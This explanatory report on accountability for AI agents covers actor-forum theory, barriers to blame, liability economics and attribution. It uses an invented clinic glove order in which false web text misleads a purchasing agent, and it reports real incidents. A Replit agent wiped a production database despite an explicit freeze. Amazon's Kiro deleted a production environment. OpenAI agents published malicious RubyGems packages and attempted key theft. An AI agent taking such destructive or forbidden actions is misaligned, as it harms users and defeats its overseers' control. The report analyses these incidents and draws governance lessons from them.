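# Accountability for AI agents: evidence, disputes and responsibility when software acts

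## What accountability means when software acts for someone

Accountability for AI agents concerns who must explain, justify and bear the consequences of what software does on someone's behalf. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting through tools, accounts or other software, with little or no human review of each step. A program that has the login, picks the supplier and places the order is an agent, while a chatbot that drafts the order for a person to send is not. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe agents that already delete databases in live infrastructure, advise patients in clinical workflows and generate legal documents.

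Several parties are involved in any one agent's work. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The deployer puts the agent to work and gives it access, for instance to a mailbox or a payment account, and is often the principal as well. The developer trains the model the agent runs on. Usually, a vendor builds a product around the model and sells it to the deployer. Tool providers run the search services, payment systems and databases that the agent uses.

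*The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) argues that this layering is fairly recent. In the early 2020s, accountability could reasonably centre on the company that made an application, because applications ran mostly on cloud services and well-understood code libraries. Applications now also depend on general models, which their owners revise without a published schedule and whose new abilities and limits even the owners understand poorly.

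Agents also deal with other agents. The agent economy consists of the markets and workplaces in which AI agents transact, negotiate and delegate to one another for people and firms. A delegation chain is the sequence along which a task and its permissions pass, from principal to agent to further agents and tools. The research firm Gartner projected in 2025 that some 40% of enterprise applications would feature task-specific agents by 2026. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) repeat this widely cited figure in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* as "directional only". They are right to be cautious, because the forecast is about software features and doesn't estimate how many of those agents can spend money. Their paper is about a national identity system for agents that Chinese state bodies have built and scheduled for public launch in the third quarter of 2026, which is a more concrete sign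 of what governments expect. They argue that responsibility is harder to establish for agents than for older software because agents act semi-autonomously, cost little to create and cross organisational boundaries.

### An invented case

Suppose a clinic uses a purchasing agent that may spend up to €5,000 without asking anyone. The clinic needs sterile surgical gloves, so its agent asks a price-comparison agent run by another company to find a supplier. The comparison agent reads a web page on which somebody has falsely written that a merchant's cheap gloves are sterile, and it passes the text on. The purchasing agent orders €4,800 worth, and the merchant ships exactly the item on the order. A nurse opens the first box and finds that the gloves are not sterile, so surgeons cannot use them.

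Nobody stole a password, no program crashed, and the order was within the spending limit. Five parties are connected to the loss: the clinic, the vendor of the purchasing agent, the developer of its model, the operator of the comparison agent, and the merchant. Whoever wrote the false text may be one of them or someone else.

### Actor, forum and consequences

Much of the writing on algorithmic accountability starts from a definition that the political scientist Mark Bovens published in 2007 in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens was writing about the European Union, which critics said had "accountability deficits". But "accountability" had come to cover almost any virtue in government, so it was hard to check whether a deficit existed. Bovens narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question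 the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

The forum is the person or body entitled to demand the account, such as a court, a regulator, an investigator, a customer or a card network. It need not be the party that gave the actor its job. Bovens points out that a court has not delegated anything to the defendant. In the glove case, an inspector could question the clinic even though the agent was not buying gloves for the inspector.

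Each element has a separate function, which becomes clear when one is missing. In the table below, the vendor is the actor and the clinic is the forum.

| What is missing | What the clinic is left with |
|---|---|
| A specific forum | The vendor posts its failures on a public page, addressed to nobody in particular |
| An obligation | The vendor replies out of courtesy, and can stop on the day the questions become awkward |
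| Explanation and justification | The vendor sends a file of timestamps with no reasons in it |
| Questions | The vendor sends a reasoned report and accepts no reply |
| Judgement | Clinic and vendor argue, and nobody has the standing to decide whether the vendor's conduct was acceptable |
| Consequences | An adjudicator finds the vendor careless, and nothing can happen to it |

Scholars disagree about the last row. Some think reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is only volunteering information. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because in many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but can still obtain redress, and because bad publicity can end a career without any formal penalty.

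The requirement also affects whether the agent itself could be the actor. The purchasing agent can generate a paragraph about why it chose the merchant, but it has no money, licence or career for a forum to take away, and if the clinic switches it off, the clinic bears the inconvenience. Percy and d'Avila Garcez expect that suitably autonomous agents will have to face accountability much as other users do, possibly under some pragmatic form of legal personhood. Under Bovens's definition, such an agent would first need something to lose. Nobody in the glove case has given the agent anything to lose, so only people and organisations could be the actor.

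Control is also different from accountability. The €5,000 limit directs the agent's behaviour in advance, without anyone having to explain anything. Accountability comes after the fact, though Bovens adds that actors who expect awkward questions tend to adjust their behaviour beforehand. For example, a vendor that knows it must explain every bad order has a reason to build better checks.

### The terms that surround it

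*Answerability* is the part of accountability that consists of explaining and justifying an act to someone entitled to ask. The vendor is answerable without being accountable if its contract requires an engineer to explain the whole purchase to the clinic but gives the clinic no remedy, whatever the engineer admits.

*Traceability* is the ability to follow an effect back to the action, the agent and the principal behind it. He and colleagues divide it into two links, from action to agent and from agent to principal, and warn that the path can end at a straw principal, a real legal person who is not the party responsible. A merchant who traces an unpaid order to an empty shell company has traceability but still has no one useful to question.

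*Transparency* means that information is open to view. As He and colleagues observe, one can watch an anonymous agent in perfect detail and still have no defendant. In their Chinese system, as its builders describe it, business partners never learn who is behind an agent, but a legal authority can find out by compelling two separate agencies to combine what they hold. Accountability is also possible without transparency, as when an arbitrator hears the clinic's complaint in private and orders a refund.

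A system has *auditability* if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to check what it did. A system can do well on one dimension of auditability and badly on another. One of the Association for Computing Machinery's principles, printed in American Scientist (2017), calls for recording models, algorithms, data and decisions so that they can be audited when someone suspects harm. A vendor could keep such records flawlessly even if no customer or regulator had the right to demand an audit. Conversely, a court can hold a clinic to its purchase even if every log is lost.

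*Human oversight* means that a person watches the system and can step in. It is easy to mistake for accountability because it identifies a person who is responsible. Percy and d'Avila Garcez imagine a therapist who supervises several language models that give advice in parallel and receives an alert only when an output matches a list of red flags. The therapist is responsible when something goes wrong but has little power to prevent it. An overseer whose attention fades as the machine keeps performing well is in the same position. In the glove case, by contrast, no one reviewed the order, but the clinic may still have to answer for it.

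*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often treat responsibility and liability as the same thing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an accountable party, who steps forward to answer for what happened, from a liable party, who steps forward to compensate for it. Strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, shows the difference. If the vendor's insurer pays the clinic €4,800 the next morning, the clinic has its money but may never learn why the agent relied on the web page. Conversely, a minister who resigns after a hostile hearing in parliament has given an account and faced a consequence without owing anyone damages.

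### Three senses of moral responsibility

Moral philosophers use two of these words slightly differently. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) argued that everyday moral practice contains three conceptions of responsibility. Conduct is attributable to a person when it shows what she is like, such as whether she is cowardly or generous. She is answerable when others can ask for, and assess, the reasons she took to justify her conduct. She is accountable when she has flouted a demand that defines a relationship and others may sanction her for it, if only by showing resentment. A review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sums up what the three kinds of responsibility assess as character, judgement and regard.

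In one of Shoemaker's examples, a mother still loves her son, a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. Her love reflects on who she is, but Shoemaker thinks it pointless to demand her reasons, so this is attributability without answerability. In another, Martha hints before every anniversary at the sort of gift she would like, but every year her husband George misses the hints and brings carnations, her least favourite flowers. She is privately disappointed, and he is answerable for the gift. In a different version, George has been having affairs and Martha swings a golf club at him. Here he is fully accountable.

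Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Her best argument alters the carnation story. Suppose that one year Martha loses patience and tells George, with open resentment, that she has never liked carnations. Her response is a sanction, so on Shoemaker's account George should now count as accountable, yet nothing about him or his conduct has changed. Smith thinks the cases differ only in how serious the failure is and how others respond to it.

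The objection is a serious one about moral responsibility, but accountability in Bovens's sense still differs from answerability. The difference lies in the forum and its powers, which are facts about institutions. Smith herself accepts that legal punishment may have further conditions. Shoemaker's distinctions are also still useful for sorting complaints. A clinic manager who connected the agent to the bank account without reading its settings may have shown carelessness. Her employer can ask for her reasons, and may discipline her if checking the settings was her job.

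### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computerisation was eroding accountability, and named four barriers to it: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. She started from Joel Feinberg's account, in which blame belongs to those who cause harm through faulty action. Each barrier obscures who caused the harm or whether they were at fault, so nobody accepts responsibility. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the barriers for machine learning.

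When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who caused a harm, which is known as the problem of *many hands*. Nissenbaum found the problem at four levels: companies in which no one person makes all the development decisions, separate teams writing separate modules, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that may itself be at fault. Machine learning adds people who choose the data, the training method and the measure of success. It also adds ready-made models, themselves built by many people, which other companies adapt to uses the makers never specified.

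Bovens found the same problem in public administration and listed four ways for a forum to handle it. The forum can treat the whole organisation as one actor, start at the top and let each superior question the next rank down, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge individuals by their own contributions. He considers the last morally far more adequate than the alternatives that punish people for their rank or membership. All four require the forum to know which organisation to approach, but the glove case involves at least four companies besides the clinic.

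*Bugs* make it hard to tell whether anyone was at fault. If everybody accepts that software has errors, an error looks unavoidable. Statistical systems strengthen this excuse because a model with a known error rate can fail and still be performing as promised. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its makers can describe every missed tumour as one of the expected misses. They also note that better debugging tools have turned some errors once considered unavoidable into negligence. The glove vendor could say that language models sometimes accept false text. Whether that excuses the vendor depends on how burdensome a check would have been, such as a comparison with the merchant's own product listing before payment.

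With *the computer as scapegoat*, people accept "the system did it" as the end of the inquiry. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the harm but has no intentions. The current form of the excuse relies on the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a program that runs without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers after Kant use it for the capacity to give oneself moral law. Medsker and Virmani argue that slipping from one meaning to the other draws scrutiny away from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment. There may still be harms for which no human fairly deserves the blame, which philosophers call responsibility gaps. But the gloves case is a poor candidate until someone has asked who set the spending limit and who decided that a supplier's claims needed no second source.

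*Ownership without liability* lets a company keep the rights in a product and disclaim the harm. Nissenbaum had shrink-wrap licences in mind. Cooper and colleagues add click-through terms of service, providers that cite trade secrecy to refuse independent audits, and manufacturers that blame the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. A vendor would fit this pattern if it owned the purchase logs and its terms excluded losses from wrong orders.

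Cooper and colleagues trace these barriers to the way companies build software and institutions adopt it, so the barriers can change. They point to algorithmic discrimination as a case in which the excuses became less acceptable. Many researchers treated biased outputs as faults they ought to correct, rather than excusing them as bugs or inherent limits of statistics. This is decent evidence that expectations within a technical field can change, but weaker evidence about accountability, because a better training method doesn't give an explanation or a remedy to the person the old system turned down.

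### What each party would ask

Cooper and colleagues treat Bovens's relation as a template for specifying who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The five parties to the glove order would specify these differently, and any of them might have to answer questions from one party while questioning another.

| Party | Its part in the order | What it would ask |
|---|---|---|
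| Clinic | Principal and deployer; set the limit and connected the account | Why did our agent rely on that text? Did our own settings allow it? Who bears the €4,800? |
| Vendor of the purchasing agent | Built the product and sold it to the clinic | Did the clinic configure the agent as we advised? Did the fault lie in our software, in the model, or in the answer from the comparison agent? |
| Developer of the model | Trained the model inside the product | Which version was running? What instructions and what outside text did the vendor's product feed into it? |
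| Operator of the comparison agent | Ran the agent that relayed the false text | Who sent the request, and on what terms? Did our agent pass the text on as a quotation or as a checked fact? Who wrote the page? |
| Merchant | Sold and shipped the gloves | Who placed this order, and could they bind the clinic? Did the buyer rely on our description or on a stranger's? Must we take the goods back? |

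The clinic also has to answer to several forums of its own, which demand different information and judge by different standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. A health inspector would want to know whether the clinic had usable gloves on the day of an operation. Its accountant would ask whether anyone had approved the payment, and a patient whose operation was cancelled would ask why software was choosing surgical supplies at all. To answer the patient, the clinic needs to know what the web page displayed when the comparison agent read it. The operator may be the only party with a copy, and it has no contract with the clinic.

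## The argument that capability without accountability is a safety problem

The clinic that received the wrong gloves lost €4,800, and it can order more. Showing that its unanswered questions are a safety problem, and not merely a headache for its accountant, takes an argument with four premises:

1. As agents become more capable, people let them take more consequential actions and review fewer of those actions.
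2. Prevention sometimes fails.
3. If nobody can trace a harm, nobody can stop it, correct it or learn from it.
4. People and companies that do not bear the cost of a harm take too little care to avoid it.

If all four premises hold, risk rises when capability grows faster than accountability. Different authors defend different premises, and the last two are distinct. Even a conscientious vendor would need to know which web page misled its agent before it could fix the fault, and a vendor that fully understood the fault might still decline to pay for the fix.

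### More action and less review

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), human approval of each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. It recommends keeping human decisions at points chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is. It also recommends relaxing the requirements for agents that have proved reliable, so the agents that perform best would get the least review.

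People also review badly when there is a lot to review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes related research, in which people who used systems that gave direct answers tended to rely on them more over time and then had trouble spotting even obvious errors.

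A deployer can also have sensible reasons to leave most actions unreviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) weighs the cost of each review against the expected harm from each unreviewed action. That harm grows with the share of unreviewed actions, because errors feed into later actions that nobody checks either. For a low-stakes agent whose expected harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy in the model leaves 78% of actions unreviewed, though the numbers are only illustrative. Once the expected harm of an action exceeds the cost of checking it, the cheapest policy is to review everything. Greater capability therefore does not automatically mean less review. The amount of review depends on what the agent does and whose losses the deployer counts.

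The evidence on behaviour is mixed too. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its models. Top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a stretch. Experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted more often when something looked unusual, so they seem to have replaced approval with monitoring. Monitoring may well be better oversight for a programmer at a screen, but it doesn't help the clinic, where nobody was watching when the agent placed the order.

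Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, cite business surveys suggesting that organisations limit the authority they give agents, and attribute this to the lack of a traceable record of how agents reach decisions. If they are right, the problem partly limits itself, because firms delegate less when they cannot tell what went wrong. But firms hold back to protect themselves, and they have much less reason to do so when the losses would fall on a supplier, a patient or another outsider.

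### The accountability lag

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* defines the lag as the growing gap between how fast AI multiplies actions with real consequences and how fast institutions can keep those actions under control. Another automated decision may cost almost nothing to produce, but properly answering someone who disputes it still takes a person with time, evidence and the authority to change the result.

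One of the essay's examples is PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that reportedly let company physicians deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, while patients who objected had to go through an appeal process that required further review. A physician formally decided every claim, so the case shows how an organisation can keep someone responsible for decisions after they have lost the conditions they need to exercise that responsibility. PXDX was not, however, an AI agent in this report's sense.

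The essay borrows the idea of elasticity from economics to measure the lag. Accountability elasticity is the degree to which an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows as its operations grow. Suppose a hospital group's purchasing agents go from 200 orders a month to 20,000, and 1% of orders end in a dispute that takes three hours to investigate. Investigations would then take 600 hours a month instead of 6. If the group goes from one investigator to two, its capacity to investigate doubles while its activity grows a hundredfold. The essay uses the term "governance debt" for activity that an institution cannot meaningfully own. It offers no data on the size or growth of this debt, so the lag is plausible and worth asking deployers about, but it is not yet a measured trend.

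One might reply that forums have always been slower than the conduct they judge. A lawsuit over a car crash can take years, but the prospect of one still gives drivers a reason to slow down. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, also points out that tort doctrines, which govern compensation for wrongful harm, are flexible and have coped with earlier technologies. Both points are hard to dismiss. A slow forum can still influence behaviour, provided people expect to face it.

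The objection about volume is harder to answer. A flexible doctrine adapts through decided cases, but the vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A settlement can still deter because it costs the defendant money, but it establishes few facts in public and sets no precedent, so other firms learn little from it. A court can decide later who should pay, but while an agent is still running, a deployer or platform needs a much faster way to intervene. In the Chinese identity system that He and colleagues describe, services that demand accountability check an agent's credential at every call, so a revoked credential stops working at the next one.

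### Why prevention leaves a remainder

Testing and review are unlikely to prevent every failure by an agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers build agents to handle varied uses without step-by-step instructions, so no tester can list every sequence of actions in advance. Testing behaviour over many steps also costs far more than testing single answers, and most deployers cannot afford reliable coverage. Hu and colleagues add that an agent's add-on skills may each pass their own safety review but together produce a violation that none of the reviews could have found.

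A sceptic could say that better prevention would have stopped the well-known failures. In 2025 Jason Lemkin ran a 12-day experiment with Replit's coding platform. Medsker and Virmani recount that on day nine the platform's agent wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, despite an explicit instruction not to touch production data and a freeze on code changes. The instruction was only text, which the agent could fail to follow. The agent could not have deleted the records if it had lacked permission to write to the database. Replit's chief executive later announced an automatic separation between development and production data.

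The sceptic is right about Replit, and the simplest improvement in many such cases is probably to narrow the agent's permissions. But permissions can only rule out kinds of action that the principal never wants. The clinic wanted its agent to buy gloves, and a €4,800 order was within the agent's spending limit. No spending rule can separate a good order from a bad one when the difference is whether a claim on someone's web page is true.

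### Stopping, correcting and learning

Tracing matters most when a task has passed through several companies. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, considers systems in which one agent splits up a request and hands the parts to specialist agents from other providers. Software chooses the agents while the task is running, so the deployer may not know which ones took part. Unless someone records the instructions and data passed at each handoff, an injured person can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the blame.

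Engineers need the same record. If the operator of the comparison agent kept no copy of the web page, the clinic's vendor cannot tell whether to repair its own product or stop using that operator. The false description may also stay online and mislead the next hospital's agent.

Still, "cannot" in the third premise is too strong. The clinic can switch off its agent without knowing who wrote the page, and Lemkin recovered his data by hand. A vendor with thousands of complaints might also notice that orders based on one comparison service go wrong unusually often, even if it cannot reconstruct any individual order. The overall argument needs only the more defensible premise that untraced harm takes longer to stop and is more likely to happen again.

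Irreversible harm is a more serious difficulty. If the wrong supplies kill a patient, even an excellent investigation cannot undo the death. Hu and colleagues criticize existing records on similar grounds, because they mostly help people reconstruct events after the harm has occurred. They want systems to produce causal evidence continuously, so that someone can intercept an action before it completes, and they report preliminary experiments in which software could estimate a component's causal contribution from the early steps of a run. That would be useful, but a record used this way is a safety control, and the case for it no longer rests on accountability.

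Accountability after the event can improve safety in two other ways. An investigation can find a fault that people then repair, which protects the next patient. A vendor that expects an investigation may also add a check beforehand, which protects the first patient. Neither helps when the harm is so large that there is no next case to protect and nobody left to compensate the victims.

More tracing can also cause harm. He and colleagues explain that a more detailed record strengthens attribution but lets a service link an agent's calls over time, which exposes the habits of the agent's principal. A trace can also lead to a person who makes a convenient scapegoat. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a cost-reporting service. According to Medsker and Virmani, it deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in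 mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because the engineer's permissions had been broader than appropriate. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no way to interrupt the sequence. They apply M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which describes a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

They go too far when they call this a failure that no human could have prevented. Their own account mentions that Amazon required two people to approve such changes by human engineers but never extended the rule to agents. Whoever was responsible for that rule could have extended it. The trace stopped too early, at the engineer. Continuing it would have reached people with more power over the outcome, though a company investigating itself has little reason to do so.

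### What a firm will spend on care

The claim about care has a formal version, due largely to the economist Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he considers a party that can spend money on care to reduce the chance of an accident. The party wants to minimise the sum of that spending and the damages it expects to pay. The expected damages can be smaller than the expected harm if victims might not sue, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to its source, or if the party might not have enough money to pay.

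For a single precaution, the model reduces to a simple test. A firm that cares only about its own costs takes the precaution if

q × Δp × min(H, A) > c

where q is the chance that the harm is traced to the firm and it has to pay, Δp is the cut in the probability of an accident, H is the harm, A is the firm's assets and c is the cost of the precaution. The term min(H, A) means whichever of H and A is smaller, since a firm cannot pay out more than it has.

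Suppose the vendor of a purchasing agent could spend €50,000 on a system that checks suppliers' claims against a second source. The system would cut the probability of a serious accident, in which unsuitable supplies reach many patients, by one percentage point. Such an accident would cause €10 million of harm, so the system would prevent €100,000 of expected harm for €50,000, and society would be better off if the vendor bought it.

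A vendor that cares only about money and has ample assets expects to save q × €100,000 in damages, so it buys the €50,000 system only if q is above 0.5. At q = 0.4, it would spend €50,000 to save €40,000. If the same vendor has only €4 million, it never buys the system, because even when victims are certain to trace the harm, it expects to save only 1% of €4 million, or €40,000.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call these the "disappearing defendant" problem and the "judgment proof" problem. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. Such a party has too little reason to be careful and may take up activities it should avoid. For example, an electric utility with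 $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because others would bear most of those losses.

AI legal services may suffer from both problems. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes them as a classic judgment-proof case because the providers are often young companies with limited funds. Many providers also limit their liability by contract. People turn to these services because they lack legal expertise and money, which they would need to sue over bad advice. So A is small, and q is probably small too.

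Delegation chains can reduce q further. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause of the harm. Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that a party that expects its probability of causation always to be below 50% has no incentive to reduce the risk. If a court can establish only that each of three companies was equally likely to have caused a €10 million loss, the probability for each is about 33% and none pays. Proportional liability, under which each would pay a third, can restore the incentive, but only if the court can estimate each party's share of the risk reasonably well, which also requires evidence.

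The numbers above assume strict liability. Under the negligence rule, which Shavell describes as the dominant form, a firm that has taken due care pays nothing, which gives a poor firm a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose the checking system cuts the probability of an accident from 2% to 1%, and a court would regard a vendor without it as negligent. A vendor with €4 million can escape liability altogether by spending €50,000 on the system. Without it, the vendor faces a 2% chance of losing its €4 million, an expected loss of €80,000 when tracing is certain. It would therefore buy the system as long as q stayed above 0.625. This is an important exception to the pessimistic result for small firms, though it depends on a court being able to establish what precautions the vendor took.

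### Raising the damages

If some injurers escape liability, courts could charge the others more. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award damages greater than the harm if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The harm is multiplied by 1/q, where q is the probability that the injurer is held liable. A firm with a one in four chance of being held liable should therefore pay four times the harm when it is, so that its expected payment equals the harm.

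In theory, the multiplier makes up for poor traceability without better logs, but only if the firm has the money to pay. The table applies it to the €10 million accident under strict liability.

| Chance of having to pay (q) | Damages after multiplying by 1/q | Assets above which the €50,000 precaution pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €20 million | €10 million |
| 0.25 | €40 million | €20 million |
| 0.1 | €100 million | €50 million |
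| 0.05 | €200 million | €100 million |

The vendor with €4 million has less than every figure in the last column. For firms like this, lower traceability increases the multiplier and makes them less likely to be able to pay.

A court would also need to estimate q, which is awkward when q depends on the defendant. The vendor of an agent often decides what its product records and how long to keep those records. Shavell's theory partly addresses this by holding that someone who conceals harm should pay more than someone who causes it openly. But a vendor with sparse logs may not have concealed anything. It may have kept few logs to save on storage, which would also lower its expected damages.

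The multiplier does not work for extreme risks. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) discusses Weil's proposal to award punitive damages for smaller harms that correlate with catastrophic ones, so that the firm pays while it still can. The paper objects that such harms may be hard to find, that American constitutional law may not allow the awards, and that the awards would give firms a very noisy signal about what to fix. It adds that governments are judgment-proof too when the risk is existential.

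*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites empirical studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect and some evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Pollution resembles harm by AI agents in that it is hard to trace and the damage can exceed the polluter's assets, but these studies are only indirect evidence about software vendors.

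### Who feels the threat

In the precaution model, the firm spends c, and the people who run the firm can respond to the prospect of paying. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the agent fearing liability, which answers the obvious objection that a judgment against the vendor won't make the agent read web pages more sceptically.

The objection is stronger when those people have little influence over what the agent does. Suppose the developer revises the model so often and unpredictably that the vendor's €50,000 system cuts the accident probability by only 0.2 percentage points. The system would then save the vendor at most €20,000, so the vendor would be right not to buy it, even if it is rich and easy to trace. Liability can still affect how much the vendor uses the agent, or whether it sells it at all. Shavell's analysis favours strict liability here, because a firm that pays for every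 accident has a reason to cut back on a dangerous activity, whereas under negligence a careful firm pays nothing however often it runs the risk.

Penalties against a company may also hurt the wrong people. Polinsky and Shavell note that punitive damages often fall on shareholders and customers, and don't lead to greater punishment of the employees at fault.

Fear of blame can also suppress reporting. A vendor with ample assets might discover that its agent has caused €10 million of harm and think the victims have a one-in-five chance of tracing the harm back to it. Staying silent would then have an expected cost of €2 million, compared with €10 million for confessing. If courts applied the 1/q multiplier, here five, only to firms that stay silent, a firm that hid the harm would face a one-in-five chance of paying €50 million. Its expected cost would then be €10 million, the same as if it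 had come forward.

That works for a firm deciding whether to confess, but much less well for an engineer who notices a near miss and worries about her job. Aviation therefore shields some error reports from punishment. An agent operator could do the same, and would probably learn of more faults. But this would weaken deterrence somewhat, so the aims behind the third and fourth premises partly conflict. A designer has to decide which reports to protect and which conduct still deserves a penalty.

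### Necessary for safety, or only useful

The argument can support a strong thesis, that agents cannot be safe without accountability, or a weak one, that accountability lowers risk at the margin. Hu and colleagues use the language of the strong thesis when they call explicit provenance "the necessary condition for responsible agentic AI". Provenance here means a record that connects an outcome to the components and parties that produced it. The claim is close to true by definition for *responsible* AI, since nobody can assign responsibility without some evidence of who did what, but it is much less plausible for *safe* AI. An agent that can only read a public timetable, for example, is safe enough even if nobody answers for it.

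Shavell's work gives less trivial counterexamples. In his model, when customers can see how risky each firm's product is, they pay less for dangerous ones, so firms take the right amount of care without any liability. That could apply to a clinic choosing between vendors with published failure rates, but not to patients or merchants, who have no say in which agent the clinic buys.

Safety rules can also replace liability. In Shavell's 1983 model, if the chance of being sued (q) or the firm's assets (A) are low enough, direct regulation of safety works better than liability, and adding liability brings no further benefit. If they are only moderately low, a combination works best. So if harms from agents are hard to trace and vendors are poor, the model favours safety rules over simply relying on more lawsuits. But a regulator cannot see each firm's circumstances, so it sets one standard that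 is too strict for some firms and too lax for others.

Firms in the model obey the standard by assumption. In practice, someone has to inspect them, ask why a check is missing and impose a consequence. That is accountability in Bovens's sense, with a regulator as the forum. So the strong thesis fails if accountability means compensation after harm. The thesis is more plausible if accountability covers every relation in which a firm must explain itself to someone with power over it, though the timetable reader is still an exception.

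The weak thesis also needs qualifying, because an increase in q does not always change a vendor's decision. In the €50,000 example, raising q from 0.4 to 0.6 would change the well-funded vendor's decision, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 would not. Under strict liability, no improvement in tracing is enough to make the vendor with €4 million take care. Across many firms with different costs and assets, each increase in q will probably lead some of them to take care, so the thesis is more reliable for a whole market than for any one vendor.

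## Which agent acted, and on whose authority

Before anyone can hold a vendor accountable for a harm, they have to connect the harm to the vendor's agent. But "the agent" can mean at least four things, and an investigator may have to identify all of them.

The *model* is the specific version of the trained system that produces the agent's decisions. The *agent product* is the software a vendor builds around a model, with its own instructions, tools and default settings. A *running instance* is one execution of that product on one task, with its own history of what it has read and done. The *legal principal* is the person or organisation the instance is working for.

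In the glove case, the developer needs to know the model version, because a model that readily treats product claims on web pages as true may do so in every product that uses it. The vendor needs to know which release of its product placed the order, in case the same release is buying for other hospitals. The instance matters because only one session received the false text, while another instance of the same product may have bought bandages that afternoon without trouble. The merchant mostly cares about the principal, who can pay for the gloves or send them back.

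A method that works at one level often fails at the next. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that fingerprinting can recognise a model from its responses to chosen probes, but thousands of customers may share that model. Watermarks, which are statistical signals in generated text, have the same limit. Conversely, in the Chinese identity system that He and colleagues describe, a parent agent can share its signing key with the agents it creates. A signature then leads to the right principal but can't show which of the agents sharing the key acted.

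### RubyGems: attribution without identifiers

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download Ruby code packages. On 11 May 2026 somebody began flooding it with malicious packages, and it stopped accepting new accounts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the packages exploited RubyDoc, a separate documentation site, to run code on its servers and fetch documents from British local government websites. This puzzled investigators because the documents were already public. The next day, the attackers tried to steal users' access keys through a previously unknown flaw.

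The public learned where the packages came from only in September, when Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx published a report through a non-profit, the Nightingale Collective. They attributed the packages to agents that OpenAI had been running internally. They had no access to OpenAI's records, so they worked from what the agents had left behind.

Some of the evidence linking the packages to OpenAI was weak on its own. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in the name or author field, but anyone can type those letters. The code looked machine-written, but many companies' models write code. The better evidence was a link to an earlier case, in which agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the RubyGems packages accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents,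 and that 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had also used heavily. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found this overlap the most convincing evidence. He is probably right, because the wiki report came out only in September, so an impostor could not have used it in May to imitate OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI then confirmed the incident but said its agents had used RubyGems for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* reports that RubyGems, in its own investigation, found no evidence that the attempted thefts had succeeded and still could not determine whether AI agents had created or published the packages.

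The researchers attributed the packages to a company, which in this case was the agents' developer, deployer and principal, but did not publicly establish which model or instances wrote which packages. If a paying customer had run the agents, investigators would have had to identify that customer as well as the developer. The attribution also relied on a second incident that showed similar habits and had a known culprit, and investigators can't count on having such a comparison.

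Willison sees two explanations for OpenAI's apparent silence towards RubyGems over the summer. Either the company could not find the attack in its own logs, or it found the attack and chose not to tell RubyGems. Better identifiers might fix the problem of finding an attack, but a choice not to disclose one calls for a duty to report.

### Identifiers in advance

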